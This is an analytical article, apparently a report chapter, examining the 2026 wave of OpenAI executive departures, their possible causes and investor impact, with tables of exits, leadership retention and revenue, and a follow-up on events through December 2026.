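McCormick, who had no known stake in OpenAI, judged the departures most harshly. Some of the company's backers feared instability, while others seem to have been surprised by Dresser's exit but not greatly alarmed. On 26 August, after Malone had also left, Cailian Press still described some investors as surprised.

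These shareholders' disappointment over the second quarter was more specific, because they could point to a number, while nobody could yet measure the damage from the departures. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Second-Quarter Sales Show Tepid Growth Compared With Anthropic* relays the Journal's explanation that they had hoped for more progress in catching up with Anthropic.

No shareholder criticized the departures under their own name in these reports, which is unsurprising because publicly doubting a company before its IPO may lower the value of an investor's shares. Josh Kushner, who had introduced Rajic to OpenAI, was helping to rebuild the management team while other investors worried about it.

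Brockman tried to reassure investors in the CNBC interview, saying that the turnover was not "actually that atypical" and that OpenAI would have different leadership teams at different stages while he and Altman stayed throughout. That may comfort investors who trust both men, but it also means that the company's stability depended heavily on two people, and the board had removed Altman less than three years earlier.

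### Whether the departures changed the price

OpenAI was still a private company, so it had no daily share price from which analysts could measure investors' reaction to the departures. There is no published evidence that its shares became cheaper in private sales after 11 August, that an investor withdrew, or that anyone demanded different terms as a result.

The employee share sale does not help settle the matter, because it ended before Lightcap announced his exit. OpenAI was also the buyer, so the price did not show what an outside investor would have paid.

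The August departures could not have caused the IPO delay, because the press was already reporting the delay in July. The April and July exits could have contributed, though the reported reasons were the market, competition and price.

A fall in the price of OpenAI's private shares in late August would have been hard to attribute to the departures. Within about a week of Dresser's exit, investors learned of OpenAI's weak second quarter and Anthropic's much stronger one. They were also watching the uneven performance of SpaceX's newly listed shares and the spread of cheaper models that anyone can download and run. Any of these could have lowered the price they were willing to pay for OpenAI shares.

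## Whether the departures were unusual

Greg Brockman told CNBC on 17 August 2026 that the recent departures were not unusual. OpenAI had announced four days earlier that Denise Dresser was leaving. According to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*, he said OpenAI was "so much in the spotlight" that people examined every exit more closely than they would elsewhere. He added that a company has different leadership teams at different stages, and called himself and Sam Altman the constants.

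A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chris Malone had also left. Malone left in the same week as the interview, so Brockman, who had managed him until shortly before, may already have known about his departure.

Brockman was right about the attention OpenAI's departures get. When Brad Lightcap announced his exit, Semafor's *More OpenAI executives exit* (2026) also mentioned the departures of the heads of ethics and safety systems in the same short item. Few companies' ethics staff get such coverage. But attention only makes the public aware of more departures, and doesn't explain why OpenAI changed its chief operating officer, revenue chief and second-ranking executive within five months. Those changes would have been news at any company planning a very large IPO.

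His remark about stages also fits poorly with the claim that the turnover was normal, because if OpenAI had decided it needed different leaders for a new stage, the company chose at least some of the exits.

### The competing explanations

Unnamed sources told Axios that the company was deliberately replacing its managers. One described Brockman as "a founder in founder mode", a Silicon Valley phrase for a founder who runs the details himself instead of leaving them to hired executives, and said he was meeting more customers and teams than ever. Brockman told reporters in July that he had spent the previous year on compute and building models, and was now concentrating on what he called the "compute-powered economy". The newsletter writer Parekh also thought the changes were deliberate, and that OpenAI was turning from a research lab with celebrity executives into a company with "one operator".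 The best evidence that the changes were deliberate is still Brockman's phone call to Dresser, which The Information reported.

Hayden Field said in The Verge's interview that companies often change their top executives before an IPO. But her industry sources, who study how technology companies go public, found it odd that so many had left OpenAI so quickly, because companies know how bad that looks. She also suggested that leaving posts empty was an easy way to cut costs before the IPO.

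The savings would have been small. If 12 executives each cost $10 million a year in cash, which is a generous guess, OpenAI would save $120 million a year by losing all of them. That is about 1 percent of its second-quarter loss. Their unvested shares could be worth much more, but OpenAI also has to offer shares to their replacements.

Field thought some of the executives were probably "just cashing out". OpenAI had recently bought shares from its staff, and people with millions of dollars can leave a demanding job. TechCentral.ie reported complaints about a "pressure cooker" culture, which would give the executives a reason to leave.

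Another possible explanation is that managers left because they had lost their old roles. OpenAI reorganized so often in 2026 that many of them had a new boss, a smaller team or no team.

### The employee share sale

On 10 August, the day before Lightcap's announcement, Bloomberg reported the $7 billion tender offer, which was open to current and former employees. It cited two unnamed sources, according to IT之家's *消息称 OpenAI 依 8520 亿美元估值完成 70 亿美元员工持股回购* (2026). According to 李's *IPO前再套现*, CNBC confirmed the sale and said that OpenAI had been planning it since the March funding round. The sale was therefore not a reaction to the summer's departures or to the delay of the IPO, which The New York Times first reported as a possibility in June, according to CTech.

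The company had held two earlier share sales, of $1.5 billion in 2024 and $6.6 billion in October 2025. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) explains that such sales have become common because the longer a company stays private, the more likely its employees are to face taxes on shares they cannot easily sell. Javier Avalos, the head of Caplight, which tracks prices of private shares, said that OpenAI's staff had owned their shares outright for some time and that companies in this position come under pressure to let people sell.

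More detail is available about the October 2025 sale. More than 600 people took part, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender*, and OpenAI raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million. About 75 sellers reached the new limit. They would have received $2.25 billion between them, about a third of the total. The other sellers averaged at most $8.3 million each. (The same summary puts OpenAI's valuation at $400 billion, but other reports agree on $500 billion.)

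These sums are large enough to change what someone does next, but selling shares and leaving are separate decisions. Former employees could also take part in the 2026 sale, so nobody had to stay at OpenAI until August to sell. Lightcap's departure a day after the news of the sale is therefore very weak evidence that the sale led him to leave. Some people also prefer to keep their shares. When Anthropic held an employee sale earlier in 2026, staff sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly offered to buy, possibly because they expected a better price after the IPO.

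Eligibility is a better test. Fortune (2025) reported that only people who had spent at least two years at OpenAI could sell in the 2025 sale. If OpenAI kept that rule in 2026, Dresser and Malone could not have sold anything.

### Twelve exits compared

The table lists the executives and team leaders named most often in accounts of the 2026 departures. Fidji Simo and Kate Rouch gave up their posts because of illness and may not have left the company.

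| Date made known (2026) | Person and post | Time at OpenAI | Reason given | Who took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | Kate Rouch, chief marketing officer | About 16 months | Cancer recovery | Gary Briggs, temporarily |
| 17 April | Kevin Weil, head of OpenAI for Science | 22 months | OpenAI broke up his group | Several teams |
| 17 April | Bill Peebles, head of Sora | About 3 years | No direct reason | Nobody; the app closed |
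| 17 April | Srinivas Narayanan, technology chief for business applications | 3 years | Family | No successor reported |
| June | Barret Zoph, head of enterprise sales | 5 months, after an earlier stay | None | No successor reported |
| 7 July | Joshua Achiam, chief futurist | 9 years | "No particular reason" | No successor reported |
| 9 July | Fidji Simo, CEO of AGI Deployment | 11 months | Chronic illness | Mostly Brockman |
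| 10 July | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems | About 5 years | None in public | Saachi Jain, temporarily, under Mia Glaese |
| 10 August | Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics | Under a year | None | Nobody |
| 11 August | Brad Lightcap, special projects (COO until April) | 8 years | To "start something new" | Dresser, for most COO duties |
| 13 August | Denise Dresser, chief revenue officer | 8 months from her appointment | Other opportunities | Dali Rajic |
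| 24 August | Chris Malone, head of data centers | 17 months | None | Three colleagues |

A wider list would add Sandhini Agarwal from the safety teams, Kaylin Voss from sales, and the three Stargate managers who left in April, bringing the total to 17 people in five months. 24matins' *OpenAI secoué par une vague de départs au sommet* (2026) counted more than a dozen leaders who had left since January.

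Seven of the 12 had spent less than two years at OpenAI, not counting Zoph's earlier stay. Even if that stay made Zoph eligible to sell shares, six of the 12 would have been too new to sell under the 2025 rule. Selling shares could therefore explain at most half of the exits. That explanation fits Lightcap, Achiam and Heidecke best, because they joined when OpenAI was worth a small fraction of its 2026 price. Dresser may have lost money by leaving early.

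The last column shows that only Dresser's post went to a permanent successor from outside the company. OpenAI gave the other jobs to existing employees, filled them temporarily, or did without them. This counts against the idea that OpenAI was replacing its managers according to a plan, and "consolidation" describes it better than "replacement". Brockman gained from the consolidation, but he took over Simo's work because she was ill, and he did not arrange the changes to the safety teams.

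Loss of rank fits more of the cases than either of the other explanations. Weil and Peebles lost the projects they ran. Achiam lost his team in February and left in July, and Lightcap stopped being chief operating officer in April and left in August. Malone had a new manager and shared his work with newer arrivals. Those five cases are fairly clear. Heidecke and Zoph might also fit, although Heidecke could have decided to leave before Mark Chen merged safety with research.

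But people who stayed also lost duties. Nick Turley had run ChatGPT until Brockman moved him to business products in May. He did not leave then, and may have regarded the new job as just as good. OpenAI had reorganized nearly six times by mid-August, so almost anyone who left in 2026 would have had a recent change of job. Showing that losing rank made people leave would require comparing them with colleagues who lost rank and stayed.

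Overwork might connect some cases that otherwise look unrelated. Simo had put off medical tests to avoid missing work, and Dresser did large parts of three jobs. Simo and Rouch both became ill before they joined OpenAI, so the company did not cause their illnesses. But a company that leaves sick executives little time for treatment is more likely to lose them, so bad luck does not explain everything here.

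### How much of the January leadership remained

A list of departures cannot show how high turnover was, because it leaves out the people who stayed. The turnover rate also depends heavily on who is counted.

A reasonable starting group is the ten people who ran the whole company or one of its main functions in January 2026. They were Altman, Brockman, Simo, Lightcap, Dresser, Rouch, finance chief Sarah Friar, strategy chief Jason Kwon, research chief Mark Chen and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. The group excludes the heads of communications, personnel and public policy, and counting turnover in any of those posts would change the percentages.

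| Group in January 2026 | People | In the same post at the end of August | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Business side: Simo, Lightcap, Dresser, Rouch, Friar | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| The rest: Altman, Brockman, Kwon, Chen, Pachocki | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Altman, Brockman, Friar, Simo, Lightcap, Dresser, Malone | 7 | 3 | 43% |

The last group's result is low because it contains the people most involved in the story of the August departures. Anyone who chooses whom to count after reading about the exits will find high turnover. The four senior women Hinchliffe counts are the business side without Lightcap.

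The result also depends on how "remained" is defined. Simo was still an adviser, and Rouch had hoped to return to a smaller role. If both count as remaining, and Lightcap and Dresser count as gone even though they were helping with the handover, 80 percent of the ten remained. If the group is OpenAI's whole staff of roughly 4,500, the 17 known departures are less than 0.5 percent. That figure is correct but of almost no use to investors, since most of those employees do not hold leadership roles.

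Four changes among ten people in eight months is a lot, but less unusual than the headlines implied. If executives at this level keep a post for five years on average, each would have about a 12 percent chance of leaving it within eight months, and the chance of four or more doing so would be about 3 percent. If the average were three years, which may be more realistic for a company growing this fast, the chance of four or more leaving their posts would be about 12 percent.

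Of the four, only Lightcap and Dresser left their posts for reasons other than illness. On the five-year assumption, two or more changes would happen about 36 percent of the time. The calculation treats the exits as independent, but they were not, because Dresser had to take on Lightcap's job and part of Simo's. It still shows how much the two illnesses contributed to the impression of a mass departure.

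The concentration of changes on the business side looks least like chance. Four of the five business chiefs gave up their posts, while everyone in the other half of the group kept theirs. The pattern is weaker below this level, because the heads of safety systems and data centers also left.

### OpenAI's own history

According to The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI*, at least 12 senior executives left OpenAI in 2025, or about one a month. Over the first eight months of 2026, the 12 departures in the table above average 1.5 a month, and the 17 on the wider list average just over two. The rate therefore rose by at least half if both counts use roughly the same definition of a senior executive, but they may not. OpenAI was also growing, so there were more senior jobs for people to leave.

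OpenAI went through a similar period in 2024. Ilya Sutskever left in May, and by September John Schulman, another co-founder, had moved to Anthropic. According to Fortune (2024), that left three of the 11 founders, counting Brockman, who was on sabbatical. On a single day that September, Mira Murati announced that she was leaving, as did Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Zoph, then a vice president of research. Altman acknowledged at the time that such an abrupt change was not natural, but said that OpenAI was not a normal company.

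By that standard Brockman had a point, because sudden groups of departures were normal for OpenAI. But the earlier ones had mostly affected different people. OpenAI lost its research leaders in 2024, whereas in 2026 it lost the managers it had hired to sell its products. Chen and Pachocki, who had succeeded McGrew and Sutskever, stayed. For prospective investors, the 2026 departures may be easier to recover from, since OpenAI found an experienced sales chief within weeks, but they also matter more to next year's revenue.

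### Other companies before an IPO

Research on young companies supports Field's view that management changes are common before an IPO. Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2009), in *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?*, followed 50 companies backed by venture capital from their early business plans until after they went public. The companies mostly stayed in the same line of business but replaced many of their managers.

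*The Founder's Dilemma* (Wasserman, 2008) studied 212 American startups and found that half of the founders were no longer chief executive after three years, and fewer than a quarter led their company's IPO. If Altman and Brockman were still running OpenAI when it listed, more than 11 years after they helped to found it, its top leadership would have been unusually stable.

Neither study can show whether the August 2026 departures were unusual. Both follow companies over several years, whereas Field's sources were worried about several exits within weeks. The startups studied were also much smaller than OpenAI, and many of the founders who gave up the top job had never run a company before. But OpenAI had already hired the kind of experienced managers startups usually bring in to replace founders, and then gave most of their work back to a founder.

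The IPO's delay makes the timing of the departures look better for OpenAI. A company that wanted to change its sales chief would do better to act in August than a few weeks before a listing, because the successor would have time to produce results. But if OpenAI had planned the departures carefully, it had little reason to let Lightcap's and Dresser's exits become public two days apart, which suggests several separate decisions.

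### Other AI companies

Executives and researchers were moving between AI companies throughout this period, and OpenAI was often the one hiring. When Zoph and his two colleagues returned from Thinking Machines Lab in January, *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) reported that two more employees were expected to follow them. But Anthropic kept attracting OpenAI's alignment researchers. Andrea Vallone, a senior safety research lead, left OpenAI that month.

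OpenAI's rivals also lost senior people. By February 2026, half of xAI's 12 founders had left, two of them within about a day of each other. The best-known departure from Google was Jeff Dean, one of the company's most senior AI scientists. Field mentioned speculation that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had not left at the same time because it would have made the company look bad.

Anthropic seems to have retained staff better than OpenAI. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in its *State of Talent Report* (2025) that 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI. These figures predate the 2026 departures and cover staff in general, so they are weak evidence about executives. They suggest that OpenAI already had higher turnover than its two closest competitors, and that the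 pressure of the AI industry cannot fully explain its turnover.

xAI had probably lost a larger share of its founders by early 2026 than OpenAI lost of its ten leaders that year, though over a longer period. Most of the prominent exits elsewhere involved scientists and founders. OpenAI's losses on the business side are harder to match, partly because few of its rivals had hired so many well-known commercial executives in the first place.

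### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations are compatible. Lightcap may have left because he had lost his old post, and his shares may have made it easy to go. OpenAI may have attracted unusual attention and also had unusually high turnover among its business managers. Brockman may have chosen to replace Dresser without planning anything for Lightcap or Malone. The main disagreement is over how many of the exits were OpenAI's decision. Among the August departures, there is direct evidence of this only for Dresser's.

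Some of the missing evidence may eventually become public. If OpenAI's prospectus included a severance agreement with Dresser, its terms could show whether the company had ended her employment. If Brockman first approached Rajic before July, when Simo still held her post, that would suggest the plan did not depend on Simo's resignation. A first approach in late July would suggest that Brockman looked at the sales team only after he inherited it.

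The cashing-out explanation is easier to test in principle, because OpenAI knows who was eligible to sell shares. If people with more than two years' service left at a much higher rate after each sale than colleagues just short of two years, money was probably an important reason. The effect of the reorganizations could be tested the same way, by comparing departure rates for managers who lost duties and managers who did not. OpenAI has published neither comparison, and newspapers have named too few of the people who left for outsiders to make them.

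## What followed from September to December 2026

By December 2026, two of the executives who had left OpenAI that year, Brad Lightcap and Kevin Weil, had their own startups, with funding or promises of funding from people close to the company. OpenAI had replaced its head of infrastructure again and lost the person who led the writing of its safety reports. Its sales had also recovered, and private investors valued it at almost 50% more than in March.

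### Lightcap's power company

Lightcap is setting up Exponential Technologies to supply data centers with energy and power, according to 观点新媒体's *OpenAI前COO新公司洽谈约3亿美元融资 估值预计13亿美元* (2026). He was in talks to raise about $300 million at a $1.3 billion valuation. Thrive Capital, Josh Kushner's investment firm, planned to lead the round, and the OpenAI Startup Fund and the investment firm Iconiq planned to take part. The investors would get about 23 percent of the company if the valuation includes their money, or 19 percent if it doesn't.

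These details are provisional. The article is a three-paragraph summary dated 9 December that names no original source and advises readers to check its contents. It also does not specify whether Exponential will build power plants, sell equipment or arrange contracts with utilities.

In August Forlini guessed that infrastructure might be among the unnamed problems Lightcap wanted to work on, and his choice of business supports that guess. Lightcap had repeatedly said in public that a US energy shortage was holding back construction of AI infrastructure.

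Lightcap's co-founder, Philip Bogdanov, worked with him in OpenAI's special projects department, where Lightcap moved after stepping down as chief operating officer in April. The new job may therefore have given him a business partner and perhaps the idea for the company. This supports his account that his attention had turned to other problems over "the last few months", but it is unclear whether he would have looked for something new if he had kept his old post. He was already interested in startups before the move. In October 2025, while he was still chief operating officer and also led the OpenAI Startup Fund, he told Fortune (2025) that the rapid changes in AI made it a great time for startups, though his role at the fund gave him a reason to favor them.

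The list of investors makes a quarrel with OpenAI even less likely. OpenAI would be unlikely to let its own fund back an executive four months after forcing him out on bad terms. It also needs a great deal of electricity and could become a customer.

Thrive's support is weaker evidence that outsiders believe in the business, because the firm already had close ties to OpenAI. It invested in the OpenAI Deployment Company, and Kushner introduced Dali Rajic, the new chief revenue officer, to OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Thrive Capital’s first investor letter* that one Thrive fund had grown to about $3.7 billion, thanks to its stakes in OpenAI and SpaceX, and that Thrive was selling part of its OpenAI stake. Her article appeared on 14 August, the morning after OpenAI announced Dresser's exit, so the exit almost certainly did not prompt the sale.

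### Weil's Warp Sciences

Weil, who had led OpenAI for Science, introduced his startup, Warp Sciences, on 22 October, six months after he announced he was leaving OpenAI. The company had raised $215 million at a valuation of $865 million, including the new money, according to *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* (Stanciuc, 2026). The venture capital firm Lightspeed led the round. Warp Sciences had a team of about 20.

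Warp wants to take over the step in drug development in which chemists make many variants of a promising molecule, sometimes thousands, to find one that is more effective and has fewer side effects. It does not plan to discover drugs itself. Drug companies have long sent this work to faster and cheaper Chinese contractors, above all WuXi AppTec, but Weil told Bloomberg that some drug companies now worry about sharing sensitive data. In June the Pentagon added WuXi AppTec to a list of companies that it links to China's military, but a judge blocked the move in August.

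Weil wants to do the work in the United States in a fully automated laboratory. Warp has bought robotic arms and AI chips, and its chemists will wear cameras and pressure-sensing gloves so the company can train its own models on records of their experiments. Weil thinks AI has changed drug chemistry less than it has changed software or mathematics because the field depends on experiments, and "the models need to see that data".

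It seems unlikely that OpenAI would have paid for such a laboratory in the spring of 2026, when it was closing Sora and spreading Weil's staff across other teams. His new company therefore fits the explanation that he left because OpenAI no longer had room for his kind of project. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, is among Warp's individual investors, so he seems to have kept at least one friend there. Her investment is personal and isn't evidence of OpenAI's own plans for science.

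### A new head of compute

OpenAI put Uday Ruddarraju in charge of both compute and infrastructure on 14 October. Constantin reported that Ruddarraju was replacing Sachin Katti, who would leave the role within weeks and stay on as an adviser. Katti had been at OpenAI for less than a year. The managers who ran the business side under him kept their jobs.

The change came seven weeks after OpenAI confirmed the departure of Chris Malone, its head of data centers. OpenAI told reporters at the time that its data center team had clear leadership. That was partly true, because Ruddarraju was already leading the team and later got a bigger job. But Katti, the executive above him, soon gave up his post, and people who had joined under Malone in early 2025 now had their third head of infrastructure since March.

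TechRadar had described Malone's job as essentially dismantled before he left, with his duties divided among three executives. By October, OpenAI was bringing authority back under one person, at a more senior level than Malone's. Brockman had similarly consolidated authority over products in May.

Ruddarraju, an engineer, told Bloomberg that Katti had done "an incredible job maintaining the commercial partnerships". He added that he would have to spend more time on them himself. OpenAI rents most of its compute, so its relations with cloud providers, developers and lenders matter at least as much as the design of its buildings. Katti's advisory role might make the handover easier, but Peter Hoeschele and two of his colleagues, who had worked on the Stargate deals, had already left in April.

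Katti also gave up GPT-Infra, a project he had run since July that uses OpenAI's models for engineering work such as designing semiconductors. It went to Richard Ho, the head of chips.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026).

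Both sides can cite events from that summer. OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model in August, but only after the Hugging Face incident, and executives had earlier answered two employees' warnings by citing the release schedule, The New York Times reported. The slowdown would be stronger evidence of a healthy culture if it had followed the warnings instead of the incident.

Robinson's criticism deserves some weight because his job was to describe OpenAI's safety work to the public, so he was well placed to notice where it fell short. Nobody publicly gave such a reason for the safety departures in July, and Joshua Achiam and Johannes Heidecke may not have privately agreed with him. Robinson left about three months later, after the Hugging Face incident and the changes to the preparedness team, and may have been reacting to things that had not yet happened when they decided to leave.

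### Two figures for the same month

The Financial Times reported the lower figure for September's annualized revenue, close to $50 billion, on 8 October. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* called this less than investors "had been led to believe". Most of the difference seems to come from accounting, although that wording suggests deception.

Mills gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider such as Amazon. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. Investors had asked for a figure they could compare with Anthropic's, so OpenAI gave them one calculated using Anthropic's method, about $70 billion.

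In April, Dresser had told staff that the same method made Anthropic's revenue look inflated. OpenAI was now using the method to impress investors, though they had apparently requested it.

Shares in OpenAI's suppliers fell on the news anyway (OpenAI's own shares don't trade publicly). The data center company CoreWeave lost 8 percent that day, Oracle 5.5 percent and Nvidia 2.9 percent, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). Investors were worried about whether OpenAI could pay for what it had ordered.

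Wheatley writes that annualized revenue grew 77 percent "during the third quarter", while Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, describes the same 77 percent as growth over a year. Wheatley must be right, because 77 percent growth over a year to $50 billion would mean that OpenAI had annualized revenue of $28 billion in September 2025, and Friar gave only $20 billion for the end of that year.

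Even so, the figure does not quite match what OpenAI told shareholders in August. Growth of 77 percent in the quarter implies about $28 billion at the end of June, but the August figures, a 20 percent rise to $40 billion in July, imply about $33 billion. OpenAI may have changed its method or its starting point in between.

### The third quarter at OpenAI and Anthropic

Actual quarterly revenue is a safer basis for comparison. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune summarized in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

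| Revenue, 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | $6.7 billion | About $11.6 billion |
| Third quarter | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth | 49% | 47% |

Anthropic grew far faster than OpenAI in the second quarter, but the two companies grew at almost the same rate in the third. OpenAI therefore stopped falling further behind in percentage terms, although the dollar gap widened from about $5 billion to $7 billion.

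Part of that gap is due to accounting. OpenAI's September figure was 40 percent higher under Anthropic's method. If the same was true of the whole quarter, OpenAI's revenue would have been about $14 billion, and Anthropic would still have been ahead by $3 billion. This estimate is rough because the share of sales that goes through partners can change from month to month.

Brockman acknowledged on 4 November that growth had slowed in the first half of the year. He said it picked up after the release of GPT-5.6, with help from ChatGPT Work and the company's coding tools. All of these were on sale by July, before Lightcap, Dresser and Malone left, so the recovery can't be credited to their departures. It also isn't evidence that OpenAI managed well without them, because most of the increase announced in August happened while Dresser was still in charge of sales.

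OpenAI's growth has also slowed since then. Its annualized revenue grew from $40 billion at the end of July to almost $50 billion at the end of September, about 12 percent a month, compared with 20 percent in July. After Anthropic's IPO in November, Landymore described OpenAI's revenue as flattening out.

### Business sales under Dresser and Rajic

OpenAI's annualized revenue from businesses grew by 107 percent in the third quarter, according to Wheatley. On 19 August, Friar had shown employees a rise of 50 percent since the start of the quarter. If both figures are measured from the same starting point, business revenue grew by about another 38 percent in the last six weeks of the quarter. Rajic started work in the week of 24 August, with about five weeks of the quarter left.

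Rajic can take little credit for this. His staff probably began most of September's big deals under Dresser, and customers who pay by usage can spend more without a new sale. For the same reasons, OpenAI cannot judge from the figures whether replacing Dresser was a good decision.

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a product better suited to Rajic's experience, since he knows the people who buy security products from his years at Zscaler and Wiz. It is a version of OpenAI's most capable general model, GPT-6 Astra, adapted for security work. OpenAI's engineers used it to write 948 working attacks on the Linux operating system and to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox web browser, Deutscher reports.

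### A valuation of $1.25 trillion

On 6 November investors paid OpenAI $11 billion in a round that valued the company at $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, cited by Deutscher. OpenAI could raise up to $9 billion more in the following weeks. The sources did not identify the investors.

The new valuation is 47 percent higher than the $852 billion of March. Annualized revenue roughly doubled over the same period, from $24 billion to $50 billion, so the ratio of valuation to annualized revenue fell from about 35 to 25. OpenAI had given prospective investors the $50 billion figure in a presentation, and the press had published it a month before they paid. The investors therefore knew about the lower revenue figure and the departures when they invested.

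Before its IPO, Anthropic hoped for a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Several of its investors reportedly found this unrealistic, and one suggested a figure closer to $1 trillion, which would have put it below OpenAI. Anthropic got the $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI's valuation is 31 times its reported revenue, but also about 22 times its revenue if that is estimated in Anthropic's way. On this rough comparison, investors did not mark OpenAI down for its management turmoil, though something else, such as hopes for its newer models, may have offset a markdown.

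OpenAI was on track to use $45 billion of cash in 2026. At that rate, $11 billion would last about three months and $20 billion a little over five. By July the company had committed to spend more than $665 billion on chips and data centers, according to The Information.

### The August predictions by December

Some of what people said about OpenAI in August can already be compared with events:

| August statement | Who made it | Position by early December |
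|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will be public in 2027, "or sooner" | Sarah Friar | In November the plan was still 2027 |
| The IPO could value OpenAI at more than $1 trillion | Forlini | Private investors had already paid more than that |
| OpenAI "probably can stay private" | Sam Lessin | It could still raise money privately, but only about three months' worth at a time |
| The exits were a huge danger signal | Kevin McCormick | The valuation had risen; sales growth may have outweighed any damage |
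| Lightcap might found a company | 王涵 | He was raising money for one |

McCormick's warning, which rested on the shares that departing executives gave up, is the hardest to judge. The higher valuation means that anyone who left unvested shares behind in August lost more than they could have known, but it doesn't show what they believed when they left. If OpenAI lists at a much lower price in 2027, the warning may still look right.

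Other predictions cannot be checked yet. A source told Fortune in August that Rajic might not last 12 or 18 months, which nobody can check before August 2027. The Next Web feared that Malone's exit would damage relations with utilities and builders. Such damage would show up as delays at sites such as the one in Georgia, where OpenAI does not expect its first power until 2028. Rajic's results should be visible sooner. If large contracts take about six months to negotiate, the quarter ending in June 2027 will be the first in which most of those signed began under him.
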